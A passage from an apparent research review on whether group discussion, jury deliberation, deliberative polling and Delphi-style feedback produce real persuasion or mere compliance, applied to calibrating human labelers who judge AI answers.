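Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 online workers and compared a similar factual task with a more subjective one. In the subjective task, workers decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, and the team chose reviews on which earlier labelers had split three to two. Workers first answered alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three with one dissenter, though some groups shrank to two when a member dropped out. Groups discussed each disputed item in two rounds of text chat, and each member then chose a final label alone. Members could also answer "irresolvable".

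On the factual items with known answers, workers gave better answers after discussion. Two smaller comparison groups reconsidered their answers without discussion, one of them after seeing how others had voted, and neither improved significantly. This suggests that the arguments themselves corrected mistakes.

Workers disagreed more about sarcasm at the start, but groups were no less likely to settle those cases than the factual ones. The sarcasm cases had no official answer, so nobody can say whether a group that agreed had corrected an error or given up a reasonable reading.

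Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. In the researchers' model, the odds of agreement were about one-ninth as high if everyone in a group blamed taste as if nobody did. But members chose these explanations after the discussion, and some may have called an item a matter of taste because they had failed to agree about it.

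Schaekermann and colleagues also tested whether groups simply followed the majority. Groups that started two against one agreed on the majority's label about half of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that their method discouraged groupthink, the tendency to suppress dissent for the sake of agreement. The evidence is weak because the other half includes groups that never agreed, as well as groups in which the dissenter persuaded the others. Groups were also more likely to agree, and to agree on the right answer, when one member wrote much more than another. That member may have been explaining a rule if the item was factual, but on a moral item the same pattern could mean that the others gave in to whoever wrote the most.

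### Toxic comments and moral outrage

Two studies used material closer to that in safety datasets. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked raters to mark a range of acceptable scores for each item instead of a single score. A wide range showed that a rater was unsure, while ranges that barely overlapped showed that raters disagreed. Raters scored 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity and 50 pairs of words for similarity.

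Small groups discussed items that had divided raters and wrote guidelines for later raters to use on similar cases. On the tenth of items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2 percent for toxicity and 22.2 percent for word similarity. That tenth was only five of 50 items, and disagreement on them would probably have fallen somewhat in a second round anyway.

The smaller reduction for toxicity could mean that discussion resolves less disagreement when values are involved, but two tasks are too few to tell. Chen and Zhang also tried giving raters more context, such as the comment being replied to. This made raters more certain about the most ambiguous comments, but it raised disagreement by 3.54 percent across all the toxicity items. If Ruth and Joel learned what the mother had done, they too might become more certain of their views without agreeing more.

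In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock et al., 2024), seven US raters judged nearly 12,000 comments from news sites for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. The raters helped refine the definitions in three training sessions, then met weekly to discuss difficult examples and how much they agreed. The researchers compared the results with older labels from crowd workers who had received no feedback. Alpha was 0.532 for moral outrage, compared with 0.300 in the older data, and 0.625 for curiosity, compared with 0.193.

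Discussion may have helped, but the study can't show by how much. The researchers interviewed the raters before hiring them, whereas the older labels came from different people. The researchers also used a model to find comments likely to show these qualities, and alpha can be higher when a label is less rare. In the demographic survey, none of the raters placed themselves in the political center or to the right of it, so they may have agreed more than a broader group from the start.

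The study also had raters take the perspective of a comment's author and judge whether the comment expressed moral outrage, not whether the outrage was justified, so it is not quite a test of moral agreement. Two people with opposite views on abortion could agree perfectly that a furious comment about it expresses outrage, but they might still disagree about which AI answer on abortion is better.

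### What people thought afterwards

None of these studies shows what participants would have answered later, unobserved and with nothing at stake. Hu and colleagues' repeated verdicts show that a group's verdicts are stable, but they don't show what each member thinks alone. The other discussion studies measured different things before and after, so their results can't be put on a single scale.

| Study | Items | How much disagreement discussion resolved | How people answered afterwards |
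|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | Grant applications | Average range of the three scores fell from 1.9 to 0.9 points | Reviewers announced their scores to the panel |
| Chen and colleagues | Factual questions, word puzzles | No share reported, but accuracy rose by 16.7 and 32.1 points | They could update their answers during or after the chat, and took a solo test on new items |
| Schaekermann and colleagues | Factual questions, sarcasm | No overall share reported | Alone, before seeing the others' final answers |
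| Chen and Zhang | Toxic comments, word pairs | Disagreement fell by 11.2% and 22.2% on the most disputed items | Later raters answered with the new guidelines |
| Schmer-Galunder and colleagues | Qualities of online comments | Unknown, because the comparison used older labels from other people | They labeled alone between weekly meetings |

Schaekermann and colleagues came closest to recording private judgments. Workers used pseudonyms, couldn't see one another's final answers until everyone had chosen, and could say a case was irresolvable. But they knew the group would see their answers in the next stage.

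The workers also had a financial reason to agree. The researchers offered each worker an extra 50 cents, about five minutes' pay, for every disputed item that the whole group answered correctly. A worker who held out against the other two would lose the bonus for all three. Because few items had an official answer, the researchers eventually paid the bonus to every group that had agreed on a label. A worker who still thought a review was sincere might reasonably have called it sarcastic to secure the bonus.

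None of these studies took people who compare AI answers, randomly assigned some of them to calibration and others to none, and then measured their judgments on morally contested items.

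## What jury and group polarization studies show about private opinion

Suppose Joel goes into a calibration meeting thinking that the harsh letter to the mother is acceptable and comes out marking it harmful. His label is the same whether Ruth persuaded him that the letter is harmful or he complied, meaning he changed his answer but kept his opinion.

To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to ask Joel for his private judgment after the meeting. Researchers have asked for the private judgments of jurors and of people who discuss politics in small groups, though not always at the right moment.

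### Jurors who would have decided differently

The twelve members of a felony jury usually have to reach a unanimous verdict. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) analyzed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. After the trial, jurors reported how they had voted and what they would have decided "as a one-person jury". They returned their answers in sealed envelopes.

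Waters and Hans write in their abstract that over a third of jurors would privately have voted against their jury's decision, but their detailed figures show only 351 such jurors, or 10 percent. "Over a third" fits the share of juries with at least one dissenter, which was 38 percent when Waters and Hans counted the main outcome across all charges as the jury's decision. Comparing jurors' answers with the jury's final vote instead gives 54 percent.

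Of the 351 dissenters, 82 held out and hung their jury, while 269 went along with the majority. About 6 percent of criminal juries in US state courts hang, so the number of hung juries greatly understates how often a juror privately disagrees. Still, 90 percent of the jurors in the survey privately agreed with their jury's majority.

| | Sided with the majority | Dissented but gave way | Held out |
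|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jurors | 3,146 | 269 | 82 |
| Certainty at the first vote (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Ease of deciding on a verdict (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Fairness of the legally correct outcome (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Satisfaction with the jury's decision (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Jury used a secret ballot | 37% | 47% | 53% |

The jurors who yielded to the majority had the most trouble making up their minds, so many of them may not have had a firm opinion to give up. But they were clearly less satisfied with the decision than the majority, which suggests that the discussion hadn't fully persuaded them.

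Dissenters who favored acquittal held out more often (59 of 167, or 35 percent) than those who favored conviction (23 of 184, or 12.5 percent). Jurors may be less willing to give way when doing so would send someone to prison. Labeling decisions don't have that consequence, so labelers may give way more readily than jurors do.

Waters and Hans warn that jurors may have understood the question about a one-person jury differently. Some may have reported their view from before deliberations. If the other jurors then persuaded them, they would be counted as dissenters who gave way, even though they agreed with the verdict by the end. This group could be large, because over 40 percent of the jurors counted this way said they had changed their minds during deliberations, compared with about 25 percent of other jurors.

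Other jurors may have answered as if they were free to ignore the judge's instructions on the law. Such a juror could believe the law required a conviction but think the law was unfair. Joel would be in the same position if he were doing prescriptive labeling and marked the letter harmful because a guideline said so.

The survey can't show how many of the 269 belong in each group. The 269 make up 8 percent of all jurors, which probably overstates the share who merely complied. It could also understate that share, since some jurors may have complied in the jury room and later convinced themselves they had agreed all along.

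### The majority on the first vote

The best-known finding about juries suggests that deliberation hardly affects the verdict. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago studied 225 trials by interviewing jurors afterwards about their first vote. They concluded that deliberation "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined". *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, reports that the verdict most jurors favored on the first ballot became the final verdict over 90 percent of the time.

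A predictable verdict doesn't show whether the minority complied or changed its mind. It also doesn't show that the discussion had little influence, because jurors often talk before they vote. Waters and Hans asked jurors to rate when they first voted, from 1 (right at the beginning of deliberations) to 6 (only at the end), and the average was 3.0. By then, some jurors had probably heard an argument that changed their mind or noticed that they were outnumbered.

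The later survey found that opinions change a good deal even though majorities usually win. When at least eight of twelve jurors voted to convict on the first ballot, 89 percent of juries convicted, and the figure for acquittals was almost the same. Yet during deliberations, 24 percent of jurors said they had changed their minds, and 20 percent had only then begun to lean toward one side.

Kalven and Zeisel also found that juries rarely hung when the first vote was lopsided. They concluded that one or two jurors who held out to the end had probably started with allies. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues report this conclusion in *The Hung Jury* but caution that it rests on very few hung juries.

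If the conclusion is right, it matters for labeling projects because their discussion groups are often much smaller than juries, and a smaller group is more likely to leave someone with a minority view without an ally. Suppose 30 percent of a labeling pool share Joel's view of the letter, and the project forms groups at random. The probability that Joel has no ally is 0.7² = 0.49 in a group of three and 0.7¹¹, or about 0.02, in a group of twelve.

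Jury studies are also limited as evidence about moral disagreement because most of what divides jurors seems to be factual. The judges in Kalven and Zeisel's research attributed 71 percent of hung juries to problems with the evidence and 17 percent to jurors' sentiments about the law. Juries hung in 10 percent of trials in which the judge thought guilt was a close question. When the evidence was clear, they hung in 2 percent of easy cases and 5 percent of complex ones. Like the grant reviewers, jurors may defer to others more readily on a question of fact than on a moral one.

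### Deciding how much to punish

Punitive damages are a closer match for moral labeling. A jury awards them to punish a defendant, on top of any compensation for the victim, so jurors must decide how bad the conduct was. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Participants first judged a case alone and then deliberated in a group.

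The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had chosen alone. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation also made the awards less consistent from jury to jury.

The results were different when participants rated how severe the punishment should be. Deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. This rating task is closer to what labelers do, since they also use scales with fixed ends. Suppose three labelers would each rate the harsh letter about 65 for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and the milder draft about 30. After a similar discussion, they might agree on 80 and 15. The order would stay the same, but the gap would grow from 35 points to 65 without anyone learning a new fact about the user.

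But this experiment compared a jury's verdict with what its members thought before deliberating. If a juror would have awarded $1 million on their own and the jury awarded $3 million, that juror may have come to think $3 million was right or may have tired of arguing.

Group polarization is the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leaned. The term can describe a change in the group's joint decision or a change in what its members say when a researcher polls them anonymously afterwards. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, notes that studies often treat the two as the same. Only the anonymous poll gives any evidence of persuasion.

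### Two cities in Colorado

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. The participants formed ten groups of mostly like-minded people from the same city. Each group discussed three issues (a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples) and was told to seek a consensus. Participants rated their own opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

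During discussion, the median spread of opinion within groups fell 41 percent, from 1.17 to 0.69 points, while the gap between the two cities grew 36 percent, from 4.59 to 6.24 points.

This is the clearest evidence here that discussion can change people's opinions as well as the answers they give. Participants had little reason to fake agreement on an anonymous form, though some may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said aloud. They gave their ratings straight after the discussion, so we don't know whether the change lasted. The experiment was also small, and the researchers deliberately grouped people who leaned the same way.

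Suppose a developer had one labeling team in Boulder and another in Colorado Springs. After a calibration meeting, most labelers might sincerely believe in the labels they gave, and an anonymous survey of either team would find little evidence of compliance. But the agreement in Boulder would be a poor guide to opinion in Colorado Springs, and the discussion would have made it a worse one. The grant panels that Pier and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern, but their reviewers didn't score in private.

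### Arguments and comparisons

Two rival accounts explain why like-minded people move further in the same direction.

According to the persuasive arguments account, people change their minds because of the arguments they hear, and a like-minded group mostly hears arguments for one side. Suppose three labelers all lean toward calling the letter harmful. Each knows two arguments for "harmful" and one for "acceptable". All three know the same argument for "acceptable", but between them they know four different arguments for "harmful". After they share what they know, each has four arguments for "harmful" and one for "acceptable". If they give every argument the same weight, the balance has shifted from 2:1 to 4:1.

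All three labelers could be reasoning carefully, and all four arguments could be good, but the group had a limited pool of arguments. If somebody like Joel had been there, the labelers might have heard that the daughter is an adult, that she asked for exactly this letter, or that a gentle letter would invite her mother to keep calling.

On the social comparison account, people shift their views because they learn where others stand. Most people like to think they have a little more than average of whatever the group values. A labeler who considers herself especially protective of parents may discover that her colleagues are just as protective. She can then be more protective than they are only by becoming stricter. Sunstein describes this motive as a wish to maintain both one's reputation and one's self-conception. Concern for reputation could make a person comply outwardly, while concern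 for self-conception could change what she privately thinks.

If arguments cause the shift, people should move little when they see only one another's ratings, or when everybody already knows the same arguments. If comparison causes it, seeing the ratings should be enough. The Colorado result counts against a purely reputational explanation, because the change appeared in anonymous ratings. It doesn't separate the effect of new arguments from a change in how participants saw themselves, since they heard arguments and learned one another's positions in the same conversation.

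The medical academics who changed their scores after seeing invented ones heard no arguments, so some shifts don't require arguments. But this doesn't clearly support social comparison as the explanation because, as Sunstein points out, other people's choices also carry information. Even on a moral item, a labeler may take a colleague's label as a sign of having missed something.

A project's choice of remedy depends on which account is right. If the main problem is a narrow pool of arguments, the project could recruit people with different views or have somebody present the missing side. Hiding labelers' ratings from one another would then help little, because like-minded people could exchange the same one-sided arguments without stating their ratings.

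### Discussions without polarization

Other studies have found that people can discuss divisive subjects for days without moving to an extreme or even agreeing much more than before. Many of these studies use deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers invite a random sample of the public and randomly assign participants to small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in a group with a moderator and question experts who disagree. They fill in anonymous questionnaires before and after, and don't have to reach a joint decision.

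In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the US for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending. They found that Republicans and Democrats who attended moved substantially closer together on divisive policies and felt less hostile toward each other.

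The control group makes it unlikely that news from that weekend explains the result. But it doesn't show which part of the event was responsible, since participants read briefing materials and heard experts as well as talking to one another. They had also agreed to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers, which many people would refuse to do.

A broader test comes from 21 deliberative polls in several countries, in which 5,736 people in 372 small groups discussed subjects from health care to foreign policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average participant's position on an issue changed by 0.20. Some of that change is noise, because people often answer the same question a little differently the second time. But the average opinion of a whole sample also moved, typically by 0.09.

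Yet there was little sign of group polarization. When a group discussed an issue, its average opinion moved toward the nearer extreme only 45 percent of the time. On average, groups moved slightly toward the middle. Some of that shift may be noise, because a group that happens to start with unusually high or low answers will tend to score closer to the middle next time.

Members of the same group moved closer together in 60 percent of cases, but usually by very little. The average reduction in spread was slightly less than a group of 20 would show if one person near the top of the scale and one near the bottom each moved a tenth of the scale toward the middle. So people can change their minds without the group becoming much more uniform, and a team that measured only agreement would see almost no effect from these discussions.

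Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied persuasion more directly, using a large experiment in which people discussed the US government's budget in small groups. Organizers assigned people to groups at random, so some sat with more liberal people and others with more conservative ones. This let the researchers estimate how a group's makeup changed its members' opinions. Their statistical method separated real changes of opinion from random variation in people's answers. The changes did not fit the usual pattern of group polarization and were more consistent with people learning from one another.

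The quality of the arguments may also matter. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and finds that different ideas of what makes an argument good are associated differently with the outcome. The usual measures of polarization may miss such changes because they record how far opinions moved, not what moved them. The association can't prove that good arguments changed anyone's mind, since people may rate an argument highly because they already like its conclusion.

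Movement toward the middle isn't always an improvement, because sometimes the extreme opinion is the right one. If one labeler gives 100 to a request for help with trafficking children and another misreads it and gives it 60, the discussion shouldn't end at 80. The political scientist Marina Lindell notes that researchers usually see moderation as the desirable outcome, because people with extreme opinions learn that other positions have merit. She also cites studies in which people with less knowledge changed their opinions more. Newly hired labelers may therefore move further in a discussion than experienced ones, even on a moral question that experience doesn't answer.

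### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion can also help people understand their disagreement without settling it. List and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from deliberative polls to see whether participants' rankings of policies came closer to fitting a single line after discussion, such as one from less to more government spending. A ranking fits if the person has a favorite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

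Suppose a user asks for a harsh letter, and the assistant could write it, write a milder draft or refuse to help. These options form a line from doing the most of what the user asked to doing the least. Joel ranks them in that order, so his ranking fits the line. Ruth's ranking also fits, because she likes the milder draft best, then a refusal, then the harsh letter. Someone who likes the harsh letter best, then a refusal, then the milder draft has a ranking that doesn't fit. That person may think an assistant should either do what the user asks or stay out of it, which is a different question from how much of the request to fulfill.

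List and colleagues found that participants' policy rankings came closer to fitting along a single line after deliberation, mainly on less familiar issues and among people who had learned more. This required participants to see the choice in the same terms, but not to prefer the same policy.

A calibration meeting could do the same. Ruth and Joel might discover that they were both judging how far the assistant should defer to the user, and that they still disagree about how far that is. This would be a very good result for a project that wants to record opinions. But the improvement would not appear in a record of only "harmful" and "acceptable" labels, and a project that judged the meeting by its agreement figures would probably decide that it needed another meeting.

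Some groups reach agreement even on plainly moral questions. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas et al., 2019) reports experiments with live audiences in two countries, with 3,288 participants in the first study and 582 in the second. Participants read about controversial actions and rated how acceptable each one was, then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a rating.

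Groups that reached consensus often included some members who held extreme opinions but weren't confident in them, and another who was very confident in a moderate opinion. These confident moderates, whom the researchers call "confident grays", had the most influence on the group's rating and seem to have acted as mediators. This suggests that moral consensus needn't come from a majority wearing down a dissenter.

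However, the participants were agreeing on a point along a scale, so a group could settle on a middle rating that everyone found tolerable. Labelers who must choose between "harmful" and "acceptable" have no middle option. A confident moderate in their group would have to pick a side and might then stop acting as a mediator. The joint rating is also weak evidence of what each person thought, because two people can compromise on a 5 when one privately favors a 3 and the other a 7.

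### Where a calibration meeting fits

Participants in both the Colorado groups and the deliberative polls really changed their opinions, but only the Colorado group members' opinions became much more alike. The two settings differed in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each condition matters. The table compares both with a typical calibration meeting, based on published labeling procedures.

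| Condition | Colorado groups | Deliberative polls | Typical calibration meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of views | Like-minded | Random sample, randomly grouped | Depends on hiring, and screening can narrow it |
| Demand for consensus | Yes | No | Usually yes |
| Secret answers | Before and after | Before and after | Labelers work alone at first, but the project knows who chose what |
| Moderation | No trained moderator | Neutral moderator | Often a researcher or senior labeler |

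The mix of views probably varies most between projects. A company that recruits in many countries may have labelers with very different moral opinions, but those who meet to discuss an item often work at the same site or have passed the same test. On a politically divisive item, a team without centrists or conservatives, like the one in the study by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, would resemble one of the Boulder groups more than a deliberative poll. A mixed team is less likely to drift to an extreme, though someone like Joel can still have no ally if the group is small.

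The demand for consensus is the clearest difference between calibration and deliberative polling. Projects usually hold calibration meetings because labelers disagree, and they count a meeting as successful if the disagreement shrinks. Some demand less agreement. Ariel and Laban let one-point gaps stand, and Lu and colleagues told annotators not to force agreement on ambiguous cases.

Two of the states in Kalven and Zeisel's research, Oregon and Louisiana, accepted verdicts that weren't unanimous, and their juries hung about half as often as those in other states. That comparison included only 64 trials from the two states, and the lower rate doesn't mean that more jurors agreed, because a jury there could reach a verdict while some members still dissented. A project that needs only one label per item could likewise use the majority's answer and keep Joel's "acceptable" on file. However,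 Hans and colleagues note that juries examine the evidence less thoroughly when they don't need everyone's vote.

Secrecy mostly affects compliance. Waters and Hans found that jurors who privately favored acquittal were more likely to hold out if their juries used secret ballots, even after controlling for factors such as the jurors' certainty. But juries may turn to secret ballots because they are already divided, so the ballots may not have caused the holdouts. Labelers usually do their first round alone, but their later labels are less private because the project can link each one to a labeler and that labeler's agreement rate. Stiennon and colleagues fired their lowest performers, and a labeler who knows that may comply without any pressure from other labelers. Anonymous feedback could reduce the pressure to comply, but it wouldn't add arguments that the group lacks.

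A moderator in a deliberative poll keeps the conversation going and has no official answer to defend. In a labeling project, the person leading the discussion may also settle whatever the group can't agree on, as the senior researcher did for the students working on SafeTutors. This arrangement suits prescriptive labeling, but if the project wants labelers' own opinions, it gives one person's view of the letter far more weight than Ruth's or Joel's. Dissenting jurors were more likely than the majority to say that one or two people had dominated the discussion, even though those people couldn't fire them.

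## Delphi studies and repeated anonymous feedback

Labelers can influence one another without meeting. A project may show Joel how his colleagues labeled the harsh letter, or tell him every week how often he agrees with them, and let him decide alone whether to change anything. The best-studied procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed in the 1950s to pool expert opinions.

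### How a Delphi study works

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three features. People answer anonymously, they see a controlled summary of the group's answers instead of talking, and the group's final answer is a statistic, so nobody has to sign up to a joint verdict. A basic study goes like this:

1. Each person answers a set of questions alone.
2. The organizers calculate the median answer to each question and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
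3. Everyone sees these figures and answers the same questions again, still alone.
4. The organizers may repeat this for several rounds. Some also ask people with unusual answers for their reasons, and circulate those.
5. The median of the last round becomes the group's answer.

Suppose nine labelers rate the harm of the letter to the mother from 0 to 100, and their ratings are 20, 30, 35, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 90. The median is 65, and the middle half runs from 35 to 75. After seeing these figures, the two lowest raters move up to 35 and the two highest move down to 75. The range shrinks from 70 points to 40, but the median stays at 65 because nobody crosses it. Dalkey saw more of these moves to the nearest quartile than he had expected.

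### Does convergence mean better judgment?

Dalkey asked questions with known answers, so he could check whether feedback made the group more accurate. His team gave students, mostly from UCLA, questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Accuracy didn't improve when students answered again without seeing the group's figures, so the gain came from the feedback.

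His explanation was that students who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed. As the others moved toward the middle of the group, the average moved closer to the answers of those who hadn't changed, and so usually closer to the truth.

But Dalkey also found that the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the true answer. In the first round, a narrow spread of answers was a fairly good sign that the error was small. After feedback, the same narrow spread came with larger errors, and he concluded that the students had converged too much. This is probably the most useful result in the report for labeling, because it means that agreement among people who have seen each other's answers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who haven't.

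Dalkey suspected that the median gave people a target, and suggested telling each person only where they stood in the group, much like giving Joel an agreement score without showing him anybody's labels. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tried this in *The Delphi Method, IV* and found no improvement over showing the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the usual feedback did make answers significantly more accurate, and people changed more of them.

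Later experts disagreed about how well the method works. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND report, called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2011) reports an experiment in which 227 people worked on an estimation task, with 11 groups for each method. The Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates.

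### False majorities

Another way to measure a group's influence is to give people false feedback about its answers. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a strong background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then showed them a false group answer. Most moved toward it. Further rounds strengthened the effect, and people generally became more confident over time. A project that treats labelers' high reported confidence as a sign of a settled view could therefore be measuring the effect of its own feedback.

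In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found much more resistance to changing opinions. They call a change of opinion "virtuous" if it makes an answer more accurate. In their experiment, 252 people answered ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each person then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, two thirds of which always contradicted their own. People changed at most about one answer in ten. Changes for the better roughly balanced changes for the worse, so accuracy didn't improve overall.

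Feedback may still be useful despite this result. Because the majority always opposed the participant, its size carried no information about who was right, and only the reasons could have helped. In a real group, the majority would be right more often than it was here. Participants also started with the correct answer more often than not, so if equal numbers changed in each direction, those who were wrong changed at a higher rate, perhaps because the reasons helped them.

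Bolger and colleagues report that an earlier study of Australian rules football forecasts supported the idea that less confident forecasters are the ones who change their answers. That would be good if confidence reflects knowledge. In the 2023 experiment, however, confidence made no difference to whether people changed their answers, while open-minded people changed theirs more.

The form of the answer may explain part of the gap between these experiments. People estimating an area could move a little way toward the group, and so could the medical academics who saw invented scores for grant applications, but people who had answered "no" could only keep their answer or reverse it. If labelers behave the same way, feedback would shift ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 more easily than it would change a label from "acceptable" to "harmful".

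### Whose answers people see

Medical researchers use Delphi studies to decide which outcomes every clinical trial of a treatment should measure. These studies resemble labeling more than almanac questions do, because participants rate how important something is and there is no correct answer to check the ratings against.

Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, worked with patients and health professionals in three such projects, one of which chose information to give patients before surgery. Participants rated each item from 1 to 9. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings, shown separately. The last two columns of the table give the share of items that patients and professionals agreed on whether to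 keep.

| Type of surgery | People in the second round | Agreement after seeing own group only | Agreement after seeing both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 164 | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 259 | 82% | 94% |
| Esophageal cancer | 252 | 65% | 78% |

The type of feedback affected the direction in which people changed their ratings, and so which items were kept, but it had little effect on how many ratings they changed or by how much. In the colorectal study, patients at first rated passing blood at 7 on average, while professionals rated it at 5. In the second round, 79 percent of the patients who had seen only other patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55 percent of those who had also seen the professionals' ratings.

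The ratings can't show whether those patients learned that the symptom matters less than they had feared or deferred to doctors about something that matters a great deal to patients. Participants also didn't always move toward the other group's ratings. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, yet patients who saw this were then less likely to call it essential than patients who didn't. With only about 40 patients in each arm and 46 items, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The esophageal comparison is also harder to interpret than the others because the groups received different lists of items.

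Brookes and colleagues recommend showing everyone both the patients' and the doctors' ratings, since this may improve agreement. That makes sense if the aim is a list both groups will accept. But they point out that there is no correct list, so the extra agreement can't show that the list got better. A labeling project makes the same choice when it decides whether Joel sees labels from other labelers, senior staff or people outside the company, and each option could produce a different consensus.

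### Reasons, given and received

If showing people the median mostly pulls them toward it, a project could leave it out and share only people's reasons. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that detailed reasoning is the best guide to the truth, and that without it people give too little weight to others' views. Dalkey had found that circulating reasons didn't make his students more accurate, but they may not have had good reasons to share, because they were guessing at quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa.

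In a real study, Meijering and Tobi (2016), *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared experts who received only other people's reasons with experts who also received summary statistics. Both groups changed their opinions to about the same extent. But in one of the questionnaire's two sections, agreement developed differently between the two groups, mainly because it fell among the experts who had seen only reasons.

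So people can consider one another's arguments and end up disagreeing more. A project manager might see this as a failed calibration round, but it could equally mean that the arguments made people think, and that showing them the group's statistics would have hidden this effect by giving them a position to converge on.

In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) asked participants in three surveys on cancer outcomes why they had changed their scores. The 967 participants gave 2,298 reasons, and the researchers could classify 2,068. The most common was having had time to reflect, at 23 percent. Another 21 percent were "vicarious thinking", which means trying to see an outcome's importance from somebody else's point of view.

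About two thirds of the reasons in this second category, or 14 percent of all those classified, referred to other people's scores. "Vicarious thinking" is a generous name for some of them. Patients' scores were mentioned specifically in 103 of the reasons, and a surgeon who raises a score because patients rated the outcome highly has learned something about patients. But 145 mentioned other participants' scores without saying whose, and some of the people who gave those reasons may just have moved toward the average.

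Fish and colleagues caution that people don't always know why they changed their answers, and may give the reason they think researchers want. Giving in to the majority is an embarrassing reason to write down, so the 14 percent figure may be too low. In the largest survey, fewer than a third of participants gave any reason at all.

Counting the direction of changes doesn't show whether the group influenced people's answers either. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* followed 55 people through two online panels that included a discussion. Between rounds, 28 percent of their answers moved toward the group's median and 19 percent moved away from it. Some of the movement toward the median is probably noise, as in the deliberative polls. To separate noise from influence, a study needs a group that answers twice with no feedback or discussion in between.

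### People who leave

Agreement can also rise between rounds because the people who disagree stop answering. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, warn that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out. If they do, the final round overstates how much the original group agreed. They suggest telling participants this at the start, so that people who feel outnumbered know why their answers matter.

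A difference in dropout rates can create apparent consensus even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 labelers rate the letter, and 700 of them call it harmful. After each round of feedback, 90 percent of the majority continue but only 60 percent of the minority do. After two rounds, there are 567 labelers who say "harmful" and 108 who say "acceptable". The share calling the letter harmful has risen from 70 to 84 percent, which would count as consensus if the threshold were 80 percent.

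In most published Delphi studies, it is hard to check whose opinions were lost when participants dropped out. Sinha and colleagues reviewed 15 Delphi studies and could accurately work out dropout for only 11. None of the 15 reported results for every outcome in every round, which readers would need to check this.

Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2020), in *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, tested a way to reduce dropout between rounds. They invited 376 patients and experts to a three-round survey about a form of arthritis that affects the spine. They randomly assigned 187 people to receive no further invitations if they missed a round, and the other 189 to be invited to every round regardless. In the last round, 46 percent of the first group answered, compared with 61 percent of the second.

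The second group selected every outcome the first did, plus one more, and both groups ranked the same four as most important. This should reassure researchers who worry that one missed round will distort a study.

The study by Boel and colleagues is weaker evidence about dissenters. Someone who leaves because the group rejects their view will probably ignore the next invitation too, so both groups may have lost such people. In the first group, 65 people missed the opening round and weren't invited again, so nobody knows what they thought. The subject may not have driven anyone away either, since patients and doctors can easily agree that pain is important. Boel and colleagues conclude that inviting everyone reduces the chance of false consensus, but the two groups' results were nearly identical, so they can't show that there was any false consensus in the first place.

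More experts dropped out of Meijering and Tobi's study when they saw statistics as well as reasons, which suggests a possible link between feedback and dropout. Experts can quickly see from statistics that they are outnumbered, which could be why some left, though the result doesn't show that it was the dissenters who left.

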